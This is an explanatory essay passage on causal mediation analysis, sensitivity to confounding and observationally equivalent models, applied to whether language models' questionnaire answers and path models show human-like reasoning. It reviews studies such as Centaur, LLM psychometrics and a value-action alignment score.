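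If all effects are linear and the same for everyone, researchers who have measured distress can still multiply the coefficients along each path. Robins proposed a weaker assumption, that the direct effect of X on a person does not depend on the value of M. Imai and colleagues report that other statisticians have called even this assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic".

### How strong a common cause would have to be

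Researchers cannot tell from the data whether the condition on M holds, but they can calculate how badly it would have to fail to change their conclusion. Imai and colleagues do this with ρ (rho), the correlation between the error terms e1 and e2. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. An unmeasured trait makes ρ positive if it raises both M and Y, and negative if it raises M but lowers Y. Every value of ρ between −1 and 1 fits the data equally well, so without an assumption that restricts ρ, the indirect effect could be positive or negative and of any size.

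In the invented survey, suppose that responsibility has no effect at all on willingness to help, and that chance decided X. Then M = 0.5X + e1 and Y = 0.2X + e2. For standardized variables, the error variances are 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. X makes M and Y correlate by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but the observed correlation is 0.4. The error terms must supply the other 0.3, which requires

ρ = 0.3 / √(0.75 × 0.96) ≈ 0.35

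With that value, a diagram with no arrow from M to Y reproduces all three correlations exactly. If that diagram were correct, the whole effect of X on Y would be direct, even though the survey results looked like full mediation.

The regression misses that direct effect because it compares people who feel equally responsible. Those who read the mild description had less reason to feel responsible, so they must have had more of the unmeasured trait to reach the same level. The trait also makes them more willing to help, which in this example exactly offsets the direct effect of the serious description.

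For other values of ρ, Imai and colleagues give the formula

indirect effect = (aσ0/σ1) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here e0 and e1 are the parts of Y and M that X does not explain, σ0 and σ1 are their standard deviations, and r is their correlation. In the survey r is 0.35, so the indirect effect disappears when ρ reaches 0.35.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
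| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.31 |

Whether a ρ of 0.35 is large depends on what might cause it. If a common cause explains part of the unexplained variance in both M and Y, ρ² is the product of the two shares it explains. A trait could therefore produce a ρ of 0.35 by explaining about 35% of each, which means correlating at about 0.6 with both error terms. That would be a strong influence for a single personality trait. But conscientiousness, mood and a habit of giving high ratings could all contribute, and two answers from one questionnaire are likely to share several such causes.

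A published experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) proved more robust. The researchers had 136 students watch one of two local newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. They then measured how important the students thought public order was (M) and how far they would tolerate Klan speeches and rallies (Y). In Imai and colleagues' reanalysis, the public order version lowered tolerance by 0.51 points through M, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.97 to −0.05. The total effect was −0.54, but its interval included zero, so Baron and Kenny's test of c would have ruled out mediation at the start.

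That indirect effect stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68, though its confidence interval begins to include zero at about −0.49. Imai and colleagues were most concerned about confounding by political ideology, because conservatives tend to care more about public order and are in some cases more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. That would make ρ positive, and the true indirect effect would then be even more negative than the estimate. The bystander survey's estimate is less secure, because the most obvious common causes, such as a generally helpful character, would make ρ positive, which would shrink the estimate.

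The method covers only common causes that precede X, so it can't show how much a variable like distress would bias the estimate.

### The critics and the reply

Some critics think psychologists expect far too much from measured mediation. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) welcome experiments on mediators but warn that even experiments cannot overcome certain threats that arise mainly in mediation analysis. They add that psychologists had paid these threats little attention.

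Fiedler, Schott and Meiser (2011), in *What mediation analysis can (not) do*, simulated data in which the third variable was a genuine mediator, a spurious mediator that merely correlated with the outcome, or a manipulation check (a question that tests whether participants noticed what the experimenters had changed). Significant mediation tests did not distinguish between these cases. Danner, Hagemann and Fiedler (2015), in *Mediation analysis with structural equation models*, likewise conclude that tests of indirect effects can hardly distinguish genuine from spurious mediation. The test assumes that the variable is a mediator and estimates how much it would explain if it were.

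The research methods blog Data Colada emphasizes mediators that researchers leave out. If a description affects both responsibility and distress, and the two are correlated, an analysis that includes only responsibility will attribute some of the influence of distress to responsibility. The blog considers this a problem for virtually every published mediation analysis. Fiedler and Harris found that the vast majority of the 2015 studies they examined considered neither another causal diagram nor another candidate mediator.

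In *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, Imai and colleagues accept much of this criticism but argue that causal mechanisms are "too important to abandon". They point out that most research, experimental or not, depends on some untestable assumption, and they advise researchers to state the assumption and report how far it could fail before the conclusion changes. Rohrer and colleagues, though critical of common practice, similarly want researchers to list the common causes they have measured and explicitly assume that there are no others, instead of making the usual call for "future experimental studies".

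This approach suits the Klan study well. A reader who doubts the result has to propose a strong common cause that works in the opposite direction from ideology, which is a much more specific objection than "correlation is not causation". The approach would help less with the bystander survey, where a plausible combination of traits might remove the effect. Imai and colleagues concede that no statistical method can recover information that the data do not contain, and they recommend better research designs as well as sensitivity analysis.

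Other researchers try to estimate the unmeasured causes from proxies, which are measured variables related to the hidden ones. A customer's job and zip code, for example, may partly reveal their preferences. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* (Cheng, Guo and Liu, 2022) uses a neural network to make these estimates. The method outperformed existing ones on artificial and partly artificial data, but it assumes that the proxies capture the hidden causes well enough, which is also hard to check. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is a weak basis for conclusive causal claims.

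### Common causes in a language model

A language model's ratings of responsibility and willingness to help can also share causes, such as the wording of the prompt. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, some classic psychological effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, so a phrase that makes a prompt resemble a famous bystander study might well change both ratings.

Another likely common cause is the persona. Researchers often instruct a language model to answer as a particular person, so that its answers vary somewhat like those of a sample of people. A prompt beginning "You are a retired nurse" may raise both ratings without either affecting the other. Personas that shift many answers in the same direction could also have produced the extra indirect effects that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found, though other explanations are possible.

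Wording and persona are easier to control for than human traits, because researchers can record the whole prompt. Suppose they send exactly the same prompt many times, and the language model gives its responsibility rating immediately. If one conversation then contains a 3 and another a 4, the difference is due to chance. This satisfies the condition on M for the effect of the written rating on a later answer in the same conversation.

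That advantage disappears if the language model gives the same rating every time, because there is nothing to compare. Researchers also lose it if they pool many personas and wordings without adjusting for the differences. Any reasoning the model writes before giving a rating is also a problem, because it varies between runs, depends on X and can influence both ratings, as distress can in people.

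The network's hidden state, the intermediate values it computes from the prompt, is a more difficult common cause. It affects both the rating and the answer about helping, and nobody can record it with only black-box access. It also depends on X, so when prompts differ in ways the analysis leaves out, the hidden state can be a common cause that the sensitivity analysis does not cover.

Suppose that 200 personas each read a description and rate their responsibility in one conversation, then read the same description and rate their willingness to help in a separate one. The first rating can't affect the second because it doesn't appear in that conversation. The correlations could still be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the three regressions would again show full mediation, with an indirect effect of 0.2. The responsibility rating may only measure an internal step of accepting responsibility, which takes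 place in both conversations. But the correlations could also be the same because some personas tend to give high ratings on any question about good behavior.

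## What answers alone can reveal about hidden steps

The answers may come from a system in which M has no influence on Y, even if researchers randomize X, record M and Y without error, and collect as many answers as they like. This is true even if no unmeasured trait affects both M and Y.

### Two systems that give the same answers

Let X, M and Y each be 0 or 1. X is 1 if an emergency looks serious, M is 1 if the system reports feeling responsible, and Y is 1 if it helps.

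System A follows the bystander theory. It first forms a judgment of responsibility, which is positive with probability 0.8 in a serious emergency and 0.2 in a mild one. Whether it helps depends only on that judgment. It helps with probability 0.9 if the judgment is positive and 0.1 if it is negative, and it reports the judgment truthfully. It therefore helps with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 in a serious emergency and 0.26 in a mild one.

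System B decides first. It looks at X, helps with probability 0.74 or 0.26, and only then picks a statement about responsibility to go with its decision. To imitate A, it has to pick that statement with the right probabilities, and these follow from an identity that holds for any three variables:

P(M | X) × P(Y | M, X) = P(Y | X) × P(M | Y, X)

Both sides equal the probability of a particular M and Y together, given X. The left side follows A's order, and the right side follows B's. In a serious emergency, for example, A reports feeling responsible and helps with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. B helps with probability 0.74, so to match A it should then report feeling responsible with probability 0.72 / 0.74.

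| Emergency and decision | Calculation | Probability that B claims responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, helps | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.973 |
| Serious, does not help | 0.08 / 0.26 | 0.308 |
| Mild, helps | 0.18 / 0.26 | 0.692 |
| Mild, does not help | 0.02 / 0.74 | 0.027 |

With these four numbers, A produces each combination of M and Y as often as B does in each kind of emergency. Any statistic computed from the answers will therefore be the same for both, apart from sampling error. A mediation analysis gives a = 0.6, b = 0.8 and no direct effect, so the whole effect of 0.48 appears to pass through responsibility. That is correct for A, but the true indirect effect for B is zero.

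Now suppose the researchers can set M to 1, whatever the system would otherwise have judged or stated:

| | A's probability of helping | B's probability of helping |
|---|---|---|
| Serious emergency, no intervention | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Serious emergency, M set to 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Mild emergency, no intervention | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Mild emergency, M set to 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The answers do rule out some imitations. A cruder version of B might base its statement only on its decision and ignore the emergency. If half of the emergencies were serious, researchers would notice because the correlation between X and M would be 0.38 instead of 0.6.

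In B, X affects both the decision and the statement, so the four probabilities must balance exactly for X and Y to be unrelated once M is known. The faithfulness assumption rules out such coincidences, so it favors A. But the balance is not a coincidence if B chooses its statement by estimating how likely a person who acted that way, in that situation, would be to feel responsible. For people who work like A, the correct estimates are the four numbers in the table.

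### Mental images and reaction times

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store visual images in a picture-like form or as propositions, which are abstract statements about what is where. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior alone could not settle the question.

Anderson's proof treats a mind as a series of operations. E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, T transforms the representation, and D turns the result into a response. Let f translate each representation into a different format without losing any distinctions, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. A rival model can then use

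E* = fE, T* = fTf⁻¹, D* = Df⁻¹

Running the rival's operations in order gives (Df⁻¹)(fTf⁻¹)(fE) = DTE, because each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it. The rival therefore gives the same response as DTE to every stimulus. It can also take the same time, if it works fast enough to make up for the extra translation.

In Anderson's example, people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. An image model might rotate a grid of filled and empty cells a few degrees at a time until the letter is upright. A propositional model might store a list of line segments and the angle of the letter's axis, and change that angle by the same few degrees at a time. Both models need more steps when the letter is tilted further.

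Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, because a difference in representation can change performance qualitatively. Anderson had accepted that some imitations are implausible. For instance, a propositional model would have to work below its capacity on verbal material, for no good reason, to reproduce certain results. Anderson thought efficiency and simplicity might show whether people use one format or two, but not what the formats are.

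The rival models in Anderson's proof have a matching step for every step of the original, whereas System B has nothing that matches A's judgment of responsibility. The difference between A and B is therefore more important for the bystander theory than the difference between Anderson's models. Whether a sense of responsibility affects what people do matters a great deal to that theory, while the form in which they store it, such as a picture or a sentence, hardly matters.

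The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system: the computational level is what it computes and why, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is its physical machinery. A and B compute the same choice from X by different algorithms. People and language models plainly have different machinery, so the claim that they reason alike is usually about their algorithms, and choices provide only indirect evidence about those.

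Another long dispute shows how experiments can tighten those constraints. In 1966 Saul Sternberg found that the time people need to search their short-term memory rises in a straight line with the number of items. Many psychologists concluded that people check the items one at a time. If each check takes 40 milliseconds (an invented figure), n items take 40n milliseconds. But people could instead check all the items at once, dividing a fixed capacity among them. Each check would then run at 1/n of full speed, and all would finish after the same 40n milliseconds.

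Theorists had worked this out by the early 1970s, yet Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, found researchers still treating a rising line as proof that people check items one at a time. A rising line is only weak evidence of that, although a flat line can be strong evidence that people check items simultaneously.

Townsend recommends experiments for which one-at-a-time and simultaneous processing predict different results. One experiment shows people displays made up entirely of targets. Someone who checks one item at a time finds a target on the first check, so adding targets doesn't change the response time. Many simultaneous models predict faster responses with more targets, because the quickest check is enough. Another experiment compares showing five items together for 200 milliseconds with showing each of them separately for 200 milliseconds. A one-at-a-time process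 has only about 40 milliseconds per item when the items appear together, so accuracy should drop. Results from both designs have mostly favored simultaneous processing.

These experiments record only responses, so behavior can rule out broad classes of hidden process when the design is right. This remains difficult, and Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still called the two kinds of system "shockingly hard to tell apart". A suitable experiment for A and B would have to change the sense of responsibility without changing anything else that affects the decision.

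### When the training text contains the pattern

A language model could learn to produce System B's four numbers from its training text, which includes novels, news reports, forum posts and psychology papers. In many of them, people who feel responsible step in, and people who did not step in explain that it was not their place. To predict such text well, a network has to learn how situations, feelings and actions go together, whatever order the text mentions them in.

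If a researcher asks for the responsibility rating first, the language model generates a rating from the situation, then a choice from the situation and the rating. If the researcher asks for the choice first, it does the reverse. A perfect predictor would produce the same table of answers either way, because the joint probability of a rating and a choice can be factored in either order. A good predictor of human text should therefore produce human-like correlations. The network may also have learned an internal step of accepting responsibility, since simulating people is one way to predict them, but the correlations can't show that it has.

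Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made a related argument about groups of language models. In the study they criticized, paired models each picked an option, gaining 100 points if their choices matched and losing 50 if they did not. Over many rounds with changing partners, populations of models settled on one option. The original researchers interpreted this as the spontaneous emergence of a social convention. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognize a coordination game and reproduce material about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 language models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match.

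Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* with results that recall does not predict. All the language models they questioned answered as if they were facing a single opponent. If each had stuck to its first successful option, different pairs would have stayed with different options and the population would not have reached consensus. Small committed minorities also overturned established conventions, and some populations switched without one. They add that a model's recognizing a game when asked about it doesn't prove that it uses that information while playing.

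They concede the point for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. In informal tests, most language models said that they had based their choices on the existing literature. The bystander chain is closer to this case, because published work states which steps should predict which. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a situation that the model has never encountered, but it is difficult to find one for which researchers already know how people behave.

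### The case for broad fit

Imitating people across many different tasks is much harder than imitating one small table. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a small number of added parameters.

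Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices were not in its training data. It predicted their choices better than specialized cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average log-likelihood corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It also predicted choices well when a familiar task had a new cover story or a different number of options, and when people solved logic problems, a kind of task absent from its training data. A system that had memorized only the surface features of its training tasks should have done badly on these tests.

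Centaur's internal values also predicted the brain activity of 94 people better than the unmodified Llama's did. Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn Centaur into a unified theory of the mind, and they do not claim to have found one yet.

They also show how a good black-box predictor can help with that step. People in one experiment chose between two products that four experts had rated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion only to break ties. Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to find predictable choices that this rule got wrong. In all of them, people had followed a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both considerations fitted about as well as Centaur, and it is simple enough for people to read.

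*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behavior without cognition, and argues that the same method could fit data from almost any source, including nonhuman ones. In one test, Centaur did predict people's choices better than an artificial agent's (64% correct, against 35%), but that may only be because it was trained on human data.

The two-step task gives a more specific reason for doubt. A player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes lands on the other, and then looks for treasure. Suppose a spaceship lands on its unusual planet and the player finds treasure. A "model-free" learner picks the same spaceship again because it led to treasure. A "model-based" learner picks the other spaceship because it usually goes to that planet. Some people use one strategy, some use the other, and some fall in between. Centaur's simulated choices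 show the same mixture, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for model-based evaluation. Centaur could have learned an implicit one, but matching the mixture does not establish that.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reported that Centaur still beat the cognitive models when crucial information was missing from a task's instructions. Centaur might have worked out the missing information from the remaining text, so Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, either removed the instructions entirely or replaced them with an order always to press J. They did this on four tasks that Centaur predicts especially well. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in both conditions, even though obeying the order would have produced choices very unlike a human's.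 On two tasks, it beat them when given only the sequence of earlier choices.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. Centaur did predict better with the original instructions, but if much of its success comes from such cues, that success is poor evidence that it solves the tasks as people do.

### Prediction, rationale and explanation

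Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three achievements that researchers often confuse: predicting what people choose, giving a plausible rationale for a choice, and explaining the choice, which requires an account of what actually produced it. A language model can do the first two well without doing the third. System B has the same limitation, since it makes the right choices but gives plausible reasons that played no part in them.

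Wang proposes a standard for judging when a language model's account explains a person's decision, and it also suits the claim that a language model decides as people do. Researchers should first name the process they mean, such as a sense of responsibility that raises the chance of helping. They should then identify weaker systems that might pass the same test. Wang's examples include a system that writes reasons after seeing the choice and one that repeats textbook theories. Researchers need evidence that such a system would fail to match, and they should limit their conclusions to the tasks and populations in the study.

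Wang gives the example of a language model that predicts people's gambles and mentions loss aversion in its rationales. Accurate predictions and sensible rationales do not by themselves show that loss aversion is the explanation. To support that explanation, researchers could change what counts as a loss, or choose gambles for which loss aversion and a general dislike of risk predict different choices.

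Some researchers regard prediction as a central scientific goal in itself, even when the mechanism is opaque. Wang doesn't object, as long as they call it prediction. Wang sets no numerical threshold for explanation and asks a study to exclude only the rivals that its own design makes plausible. For a language model trained on human text, System B is clearly one of those rivals, and a questionnaire that records X, M and Y once cannot exclude it.

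### People are black boxes too

Nobody has observed the hidden steps in people either. Wang cites a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which argued that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. People may therefore work like System B at least some of the time. Barrie and Törnberg note that people also absorb published research. In coordination games, for example, economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium that theory predicts.

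It seems unfair to forbid inferring a chain of steps from a language model's answers if psychologists may do the same with people's questionnaires. Wang replies that the comparison supports caution, because psychologists do not take people's explanations at face value either. That seems right about questionnaires, since a five-step SEM fitted to human ratings is also open to the decide-first interpretation. But psychologists also have evidence about people that isn't available for a language model behind a black-box interface.

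Response times are the most familiar example. Experiments like Townsend's use people's response times to rule out some kinds of process. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however difficult the choice, so its speed reveals much less. Binz and colleagues instead compared people's response times with Centaur's uncertainty about each choice. Regressions based on that uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation, against 77% for the cognitive models. This is further evidence that Centaur predicts people well, but it doesn't measure how long Centaur's own steps take. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found in their own tests that Centaur's reaction times and short-term memory differed considerably from people's.

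Brain damage provides another kind of evidence, because it changes the machinery and not just the input, but this evidence has serious limits. Damage to the right half of the brain tends to affect spatial tasks, while damage to the left tends to affect language. Anderson pointed out that this need not mean that people store pictures on the right and words on the left. They might store everything as propositions and keep the procedures for spatial tasks on the right. An injury that removed only someone's sense of responsibility would help to separate A from B, but injuries are rarely so selective. Researchers can make far more precise changes to a language model whose weights they can download, so in that respect it is less of a black box than a person.

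When two people give the same pattern of answers, their similar brains and upbringings already make it likely that similar processes produced it. A person and a language model have no such common background. Suppose matching paths have a probability of 0.9 if two systems share a process and 0.6 if they do not. (The second figure is high because a language model can learn the pattern from text.) A match then multiplies the odds of a shared process by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A probability that started at 90%, as it might for two people, rises to 93%, while one that started at 20% rises to only 27%.

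Biology doesn't guarantee a shared process, though, since people with similar brains use quite different strategies in the two-step task. And someone who thinks training on human text is itself likely to produce human-like steps will start well above 20% for language models.

### Is a mismatch stronger evidence than a match?

Anderson noted that proving one model wrong also proves all of its equivalents wrong. If a language model's answers differ clearly from those of System A, the model is neither A nor a perfect imitation of A. If the answers agree, it could be either.

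The invented probabilities point the same way, since a mismatch multiplies the odds of a shared process by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, a much bigger change than a match produces. But that result assumes that two systems with the same process nearly always show the same paths. Karasavva and Mikami's students did not show the orderly chain that other bystander studies have found, and presumably they had ordinary human minds. If human groups often differ, a mismatch with a language model is weaker evidence:

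| How often human groups match | Probability of a match, same process | Probability of a match, different process | Effect of a match on the odds | Effect of a mismatch on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | 0.9 | 0.6 | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |
| Often not | 0.6 | 0.4 | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |

In the second row, a mismatch lowers the odds by the same factor as a match raises them.

A mismatch can also have causes other than the decision process, such as a different understanding of the task. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models a set of causal puzzles that 48 students had solved in an earlier study. In each puzzle, two independent causes can produce one effect. Dettki and colleagues then fitted the same small model to each solver's answers:

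P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths of the causes are m₁ and m₂, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. The formula described most of the language models well, and for many of them it also predicted answers to puzzles that Dettki and colleagues had left out of the fitting. The main argument for fitting cognitive models to language models is that a few numbers can summarize many answers and be used to make testable predictions about new ones.

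When the language models reasoned step by step, the rank correlation between their answers and the students' reached about 0.85. Yet most of the models lacked two well-known human biases. First, when an effect has occurred, the presence of one cause makes the other less likely, but people lower their estimate of the other cause too little. Most of the models lowered it much more. Second, when people know nothing about the effect, they tend to let the presence of one cause influence their estimate of the other, although the puzzle describes the causes as independent.

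Comparing biases was more informative than measuring the correlation, which was high despite these differences. But Dettki and colleagues also found that most language models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient for the effect, whereas people allowed more for unmentioned causes. Two solvers could differ in that assumption and still use the same method of reasoning. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that these language models make the same causal judgments as people than against the claim that they share a method.

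Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, drew the stronger conclusion from similar evidence that the processes underlying language models' and people's decisions are fundamentally different. They gave three psychological tests to five language models from 2024 and 2025, and recruited 120 people for each test. In one, the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks and must learn which decks pay off in the long run. All five language models beat the human players. Li and colleagues then fitted a standard learning model to the choices of both groups. The language models had higher learning rates, reacted more strongly to outcomes and chose more consistently than the people did.

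The behavior certainly differed, with people drawing about equally from the two good decks in the last ten rounds while each language model preferred one of them. It is harder to establish whether the processes differed, because the learning rate estimates assume that the learning model is right for both groups. A language model with the full record of earlier rounds in its prompt also doesn't have to remember them, so it could seem to learn faster even if it weighed the evidence as people do. To check this, researchers could give people the same written record and see whether their estimated learning rates move toward those of the language models.

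## Path models fitted to questionnaire answers

A path coefficient summarizes how answers vary together across respondents. Human respondents differ in temperament, experience and mood. Researchers who give a human survey to a language model have to decide what counts as a respondent, and that decision determines what the coefficients describe.

### People, personas, runs and models

| Each respondent is | What differs between respondents | What a positive covariance between responsibility and helping means |
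|---|---|---|
| a person | traits, experience, mood, answering habits | people who feel more responsible tend to be more willing to help |
| one run of a language model with a fixed prompt | the random choice of tokens | runs that happen to contain a high responsibility rating tend to contain a high helping rating |
| a persona given to a language model | the description in the prompt, plus random choices | descriptions that raise one rating tend to raise the other |
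| a different language model | training data, training methods, size | models that give high ratings on one scale tend to give them on the other |

Even the first row describes differences between people, not the order of events inside any one person. The other rows are further still from showing that a language model reasons as people do.

Suppose researchers run a model repeatedly with fixed prompts, asking about responsibility in one conversation and about helping in a fresh one. The random choices in the first conversation do not influence the second, so the expected covariance between the two ratings across runs is zero, whatever happens inside the network. The ratings can vary together only if one of them, or something that depends on it, appears in the prompt for the other. A path coefficient across runs therefore measures how earlier text in a conversation influences later text.

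Pooling answers from several models can create a covariance that is absent within each one. Suppose that in each of two models the two ratings are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but one model averages 2 on both scales and the other averages 4. The difference between the models adds 1 to each variance and 1 to the covariance, so the correlation in the pooled data is 1/2.

### Whether the questionnaire measures the same thing

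Before comparing path coefficients between people and language models, researchers need some evidence of measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. *Position* (2025), a critique of giving human tests to AI systems, calls it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. The measurement model for group g is

answer to item i = τig + λig·F + error

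where τ, the intercept, is the answer expected when the latent variable F is zero. Invariance comes in degrees:

| Level | What must be equal in the two groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items belong to which latent variable | the general form of the model |
| Metric | also the loadings λ | variances of latent variables and the paths between them |
| Scalar | also the intercepts τ | averages of latent variables |
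| Residual | also the error variances | raw scale scores |

To test metric invariance, researchers fit the SEM to both groups at once, first with separate loadings and then with the loadings constrained to be equal. If the fit becomes much worse, the loadings differ. Paths are then hard to compare, because "one unit of responsibility" does not mean the same thing in the two groups.

For *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to answer as British people of a given age, gender and ethnicity, in four studies with about 300 respondents each. The simulated answers reproduced the intended factor structure in three of the four studies. Tests against human samples supported configural and metric invariance, and also scalar invariance for two newly written scales. But the distributions and variances of the scores differed markedly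 from the human ones, and Cipriani and colleagues recommend such data only for early work on a scale.

Other studies found that the human trait structure fits language models' answers poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes one by Dorner and colleagues (2023), who gave a standard personality questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and the human five-trait structure fitted badly even where the items of a scale correlated well with each other. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites similar failures in later work by Peereboom and colleagues.

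Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a likely reason. They treated 56 language models as 56 respondents to a 300-item personality inventory. Some of its items for neuroticism are forward-keyed ("I worry about things") and others are reverse-keyed ("I keep my cool"). If θ is the trait, b a tendency to give high or low ratings whatever the item says, and m the midpoint of the scale, then

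average forward answer = θ + b

average reverse answer = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the response bias moves them in the same direction. The averages correlated at −0.82 across 20,993 people and at +0.68 across the language models. If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance, which is 9% for people and 84% for the models. Across all five personality traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance for people and 81–90% for models.

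This kind of bias makes a bad scale look reliable. On questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an internal consistency of 0.85 to 0.96, but on balanced ones it fell to about zero. Meyer and colleagues did not fit path models, but the same bias would distort them. If all the items about responsibility and helping are forward-keyed, the variance of b adds to the covariance between the two scales, so a path may appear between unrelated traits. The distortion is probably smaller between questionnaires than within one, because a model's bias was less stable across types of instrument.

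Language models also differ in how readily they claim to have feelings. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores. Models higher on this dimension tended to endorse more statements about inner experience and give fewer socially desirable answers. If researchers fitted the bystander chain to these 50 models, "I feel responsible" and "I would feel distressed" might correlate simply because some developers trained their models not to claim feelings.

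Personas given to a single model can behave quite differently from a sample of models, so a scale that fails for one kind of sample may work reasonably well for another. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study of workplace questionnaires, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively in all 31 models they checked, at −0.52 on average, as they should if the content of the items matters.

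### Privacy, prosocial attitudes and data sharing

Chen, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, tested ten language models in November 2025, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, none of which is near the frontier today. Each model completed three questionnaires 100 times, answering on a 7-point scale. The questionnaires measured privacy concern, prosocial attitudes such as trying to help others, and acceptance of data sharing and surveillance in a pandemic.

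In Chen and colleagues' SEM, privacy concern and prosocial attitudes each have paths to three outcomes: willingness to give up privacy for public health, past acceptance of surveillance, and willingness to share data in the future. They expected the three paths from prosocial attitudes to be positive and the three from privacy concern to be negative.

Chen and colleagues took these signs from earlier research and did not fit the same SEM to human answers. The evidence for the positive signs is fairly direct, since in a 2020 study prosocial responsibility predicted willingness to sacrifice privacy (0.46) and to accept future surveillance (0.41). The evidence for the negative signs is less direct. In a 2004 study, privacy concern lowered people's trust in companies (−0.34) and raised their sense of risk (0.26). Trust increased their willingness to reveal information (0.23), and sense of risk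 reduced it (−0.63). Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results gives an indirect effect of about −0.24. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects of privacy concern on accepting surveillance can be weak, so a language model that fails to reproduce a negative sign has not clearly departed from human behavior.

For each path, they convert the coefficient β and its standard error SE into a loss:

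loss = −ln Φ(s·β/SE)

Here s is the expected sign, +1 or −1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a rough degree of confidence that the coefficient has the expected sign. A coefficient two standard errors from zero has a loss of 0.02 if its sign is right and 3.78 if it is wrong. A coefficient of zero has a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Chen and colleagues average the loss over the six paths to get the model's score, which they call the Value–Action Alignment Rate, so a lower score is better.

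| Model | Score | Expected signs, out of 6 | Paths with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.111 | 6 | 2, both as expected |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.225 | 6 | none |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.234 | 5 | 4, all as expected |
| Amazon Titan | 0.474 | 4, and one path at zero | none |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.858 | 2 | none |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.864 | 4 | none |
| Mistral 7B | 2.266 | 2 | 1, with the wrong sign |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.914 | 2 | 2, both with the wrong sign |

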